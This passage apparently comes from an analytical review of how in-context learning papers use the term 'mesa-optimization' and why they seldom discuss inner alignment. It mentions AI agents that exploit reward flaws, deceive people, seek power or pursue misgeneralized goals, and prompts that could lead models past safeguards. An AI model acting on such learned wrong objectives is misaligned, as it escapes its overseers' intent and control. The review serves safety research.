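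In the 2024 revision, von Oswald and colleagues dropped the refusal and the mention of the safety community. They now say their results "complement the theoretical work" of Hubinger and colleagues by providing a concrete toy model in which mesa-optimization occurs. They add that characterizing mesa-optimization outside their controlled setting will take more work.

Lack of space probably wasn't the only reason for the change, since the revised discussion still covers learning rules in the brain, theories that treat intelligence as prediction, and the debate over whether language models only memorize correlations. But the explanation may be mundane, because a sentence that only announces a refusal is easy to cut, and the revision is laid out like a journal article, with a separate methods section and supplementary material.

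The new wording is more informative in one respect, because it connects the result to a question raised in the 2019 paper. Von Oswald and colleagues say that gradient descent selected an optimization algorithm over the other solutions available to the network. They attribute this partly to the tasks, which least squares can solve, and partly to the transformer's ability to approximate least squares efficiently. This partly answers, for their toy setting, the question of when training produces optimizers. They don't ask when such an optimizer would have the wrong objective.

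### A safety agenda that asks about mechanisms

Anwar and colleagues are the main exception, since they discuss mesa-optimization in a research agenda about safety. The first of the agenda's 18 challenges is that nobody understands how in-context learning works. They describe two competing theories. One is that the model applies patterns it learned in training, and the other is that it is a mesa-optimizer, which they define as having both a learned algorithm and a learned objective.

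That definition easily allows for questions about inner alignment, but Anwar and colleagues mostly ask about mechanisms. They want to know which algorithm transformers use for linear regression, and how to distinguish mesa-optimization from other kinds of in-context learning. They also ask which mesa-objectives transformers can optimize. Here they seem to be asking what a transformer can learn from its context rather than what goals it might have, because they go on to discuss whether the regression results extend to harder learning tasks.

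The risks they do describe come from the prompt. A developer can test a model before release, but what the model later learns from a user's prompt might give it a dangerous ability or lead it to bypass a safeguard. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If this were true of real language models, safety training might never be able to block every harmful prompt. However, the proof relies on hand-built weights and unrealistically long prompts, so they say its practical implications are unclear.

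In these cases, the person writing the prompt supplies the harmful objective, whereas in an inner alignment failure the model already has the wrong objective after training. Safety researchers who studied in-context learning may have concentrated on harmful prompts because users could already demonstrate them on real systems in 2024.

The agenda does cover wrong goals, but in a separate section on language models that act as agents, where it warns that pursuing goals may lead models to exploit flaws in their reward, deceive people or seek power. Langosco, who led the study of agents that ran past the coin, co-wrote the agenda, so the group must have known about the problem. They say they prioritized challenges that are "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)". A conflict of objectives inside an in-context learner was speculative then and mostly still is, which may explain why they left it out,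 though they don't say so.

### The one reason that authors give

Zheng and colleagues are the only authors in the table who give a reason for not discussing risk. Under the heading "Limitations and social impact", they describe their work as mainly theoretical and write that they "do not see a direct social impact" of their theory. Machine learning conferences often ask for such a statement, so this one may be partly a formality.

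The statement is reasonable for a theorem about one linear attention layer. But Zheng and colleagues open with the success of large models such as GPT-3 and present mesa-optimization as a possible explanation of how those models learn from prompts. If that explanation is correct, some widely used systems contain learned optimizers, which would matter to society.

The remaining explanations are inferences from what the papers study and how they use their terms. No author in the table gives any of them as a reason for not discussing risk.

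### One term, several meanings

"Mesa-optimizer" has gradually lost its connection with wrong goals. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the word mainly to discuss a possible difference between the training objective and the learned one. Von Oswald and colleagues say they use it to emphasize that the mechanism is learned through training rather than built into the model. That distinction would apply equally well if the learned objective were always perfect.

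Zheng and colleagues describe the mesa-optimization hypothesis more loosely, as the idea that transformers learn some algorithms during training and that running the model amounts to optimizing an inner objective on the data in the prompt. They also state a "condition for success" of the mesa-optimizer, where success means predicting the next state correctly. To someone worried about inner alignment, a mesa-optimizer that succeeds at the wrong objective would be the worst case.

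Some safety papers have changed the meaning of mesa-optimization in the opposite direction. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents through monitoring, incentives and sanctions. It describes mesa-optimization as a problem in which models become internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from the ones specified in training. Unlike the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, this one requires the objective to be wrong.

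Papers use the word "mesa-optimizer" differently, so someone who learned it from one paper could easily misread another. Suppose a network fits a rule to its prompt by gradient descent on exactly the loss its designers intended. Zheng and colleagues would call it a mesa-optimizer. Under the description in *Institutional AI*, it wouldn't be one, because its objective doesn't diverge from the intended one. Under the 2019 definition, it would depend on whether the network searches and explicitly represents its objective.

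The change in what "mesa-optimization" means probably makes it easier to leave out inner alignment, since a paper about learned algorithms has no obvious reason to mention wrong goals. It can't fully explain the omission in the sequence study, which acknowledges the older meaning but declines to discuss it. The omission may also have contributed to the change, with the word losing its association with risk because so many papers used it without mentioning any.

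### Objectives that rarely conflict

Perhaps researchers don't discuss a conflict between objectives because their experiments hardly ever produce one. This explanation seems the most convincing because it would make the omission reasonable. In the sequence experiments, fitting neighbouring states is a very good way to predict the next state, so the in-context objective serves the base objective. Von Oswald and colleagues go further and say that the learned algorithm is equivalent to finding the most probable rule under the correct Bayesian prior.

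That is slightly overstated. Ridge regression gives the most probable rule if the rules come from a Gaussian distribution, but the rules in their main experiments were orthogonal matrices. In one dimension, an orthogonal rule can only multiply by 1 or −1. If a state of 1 is followed by a noisy −0.8, the most probable multiplier is −1, but ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 would give $-0.8/1.1$, or about −0.73. The in-context objective therefore differs slightly from the ideal one even on the training data, but this only makes the predictions less accurate.

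The objectives conflict more seriously when the trained transformer reads regression examples and fits both false and true pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues report this in the same paper, so a lack of conflict can't explain why they don't connect their results with inner alignment. They describe the failure only as suboptimal regression performance. Zheng and colleagues similarly call it a "capability limitation" when predictions average a fifth of the correct value.

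These descriptions are fair, but authors who treat every failure as a lack of capability are unlikely to notice one that isn't.

### Errors are easier to measure than goals

Regression allows researchers to prove what training will produce. The convergence proof by Zheng and colleagues is a good example. Under their assumptions about the data and the starting weights, most of the relevant weights stay at zero and the rest are copies of two numbers. One, $a$, comes from the query and key matrices, and the other, $b$, from the value and output matrices. Training moves these two numbers downhill on

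$$\tilde\ell(a,b)=\frac{(c_2-c_1ab)^2}{2c_1}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the length of the training sequences and on averages over the data. The function isn't convex, but every pair with $ab=c_2/c_1$ is a minimum, and the slope is zero nowhere else except at $a=b=0$. The product $ab$ sets the step size of the gradient step that the trained layer performs.

Different starting values lead to different values of $a$ and $b$ but to the same product. Zheng and colleagues ran simulations in which the coordinates of the first state had a standard deviation of 0.5. The theory predicts a product of about 0.8 for long sequences, and the product in the simulations approached that value whether it started at 0.01, 0.75 or 4.

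Nobody can yet write down a comparable function for whether an agent is pursuing a coin or just running to the right. Even the test for goal-directedness that Langosco and colleagues proposed is practical only in small grid worlds. Researchers who want to prove theorems therefore have good reason to choose regression. Dragutinović and colleagues similarly say that much of the theory is about linear attention because it is mathematically convenient.

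This explains what researchers choose to study better than what they leave out of their discussion sections, where they often speculate about things they can't prove. Some parts of the inner alignment problem also aren't hard to measure. For example, calculating the error that the false pairs cause doesn't require a theory of what a goal is.

### Better layers and doubts about the concept

Some researchers value finding a learned optimizer because they can then build a better one. In the abstract of their sequence study, von Oswald and colleagues promise to inform the design of new transformer layers. They also present the mesa-layer as a test of their theory, since replacing an approximate optimizer with an exact one should improve performance if the theory is right. On the simulated systems, a model with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed every other model they tried, including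 seven-layer transformers. Researchers then pursued the same idea in larger language models with MesaNet.

Researchers who develop a useful new layer have a reason to write about its efficiency, but they could also write about risk. The papers by Zheng and colleagues and by Dragutinović and colleagues don't introduce new layers, and they discuss risk no more than the sequence study does. The practical benefits may explain why the term has become popular, but not why researchers write so little about risk.

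Doubts about the concept of mesa-optimization are another possible reason. Some researchers don't think these networks should be called optimizers, as the dispute over whether an optimizer must accept a new objective shows. But much of that dispute took place on forums among people who follow AI safety, and none of the papers in the table gives such doubts as a reason. A sceptic would also be unlikely to put "mesa-optimization" in a title. Doubts might explain why other researchers avoid the term, but researchers rarely explain why they don't use a term.

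### Who tests for wrong goals

Researchers motivated by safety do test for wrong goals, but usually in reinforcement learning agents such as those trained on CoinRun. Pierucci and colleagues follow this division. They introduce mesa-optimization as a structural problem and give the research on in-context learning a single sentence. They cite goal misgeneralization, including the agents that missed the coin, as the most direct empirical evidence that goals emerge spontaneously.

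In-context learning papers cite the 2019 framework without discussing its central worry, and *Institutional AI* discusses the worry but makes little use of the in-context experiments. It is probably right about which evidence bears more directly on goals. But the CoinRun agents couldn't learn during a level, so those experiments provide no evidence about goals in a system that learns from its context.

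An in-context learning paper could reasonably leave the tests to others as a division of labour, and could say so in one sentence. Division of labour explains the field as a whole less well, because it leaves open why so few people do both kinds of work. Part of the reason is probably that proving that a linear layer converges takes quite different skills from training an agent in thousands of game levels.

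### The idea outside machine learning theory

By 2026, the safety meaning of mesa-optimization had also reached readers who may never see the in-context learning papers. Lecture notes by Hanada, a physicist, explain mesa-optimizers, inner alignment and deceptive alignment. The notes come from a course at Queen Mary University of London for third- and fourth-year students, some from outside the mathematics school. They explain matrix multiplication from scratch, and Hanada says they contain no new results. That they cover mesa-optimizers suggests the idea has become part of general teaching about language models, but it isn't evidence that such models contain mesa-optimizers.

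In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues use mesa-optimization to support a policy argument. They argue that if models can acquire objectives of their own, training alone can't guarantee good behaviour, so institutions must monitor the agents and make harmful actions unattractive. Their case for expecting mesa-optimization resembles the one in the 2019 paper, but their section on it leaves out that paper's reasons to expect fewer learned optimizers, such as the computation that search requires at run time.

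Pierucci and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a transformer optimizes the base objective or the mesa-objective during training. This mixes up two processes. Training optimizes the base objective by definition, and the uncertainty is about what the trained model does when it runs. The in-context experiments could have made this clearer, because both processes are visible in von Oswald and colleagues' sequence models.
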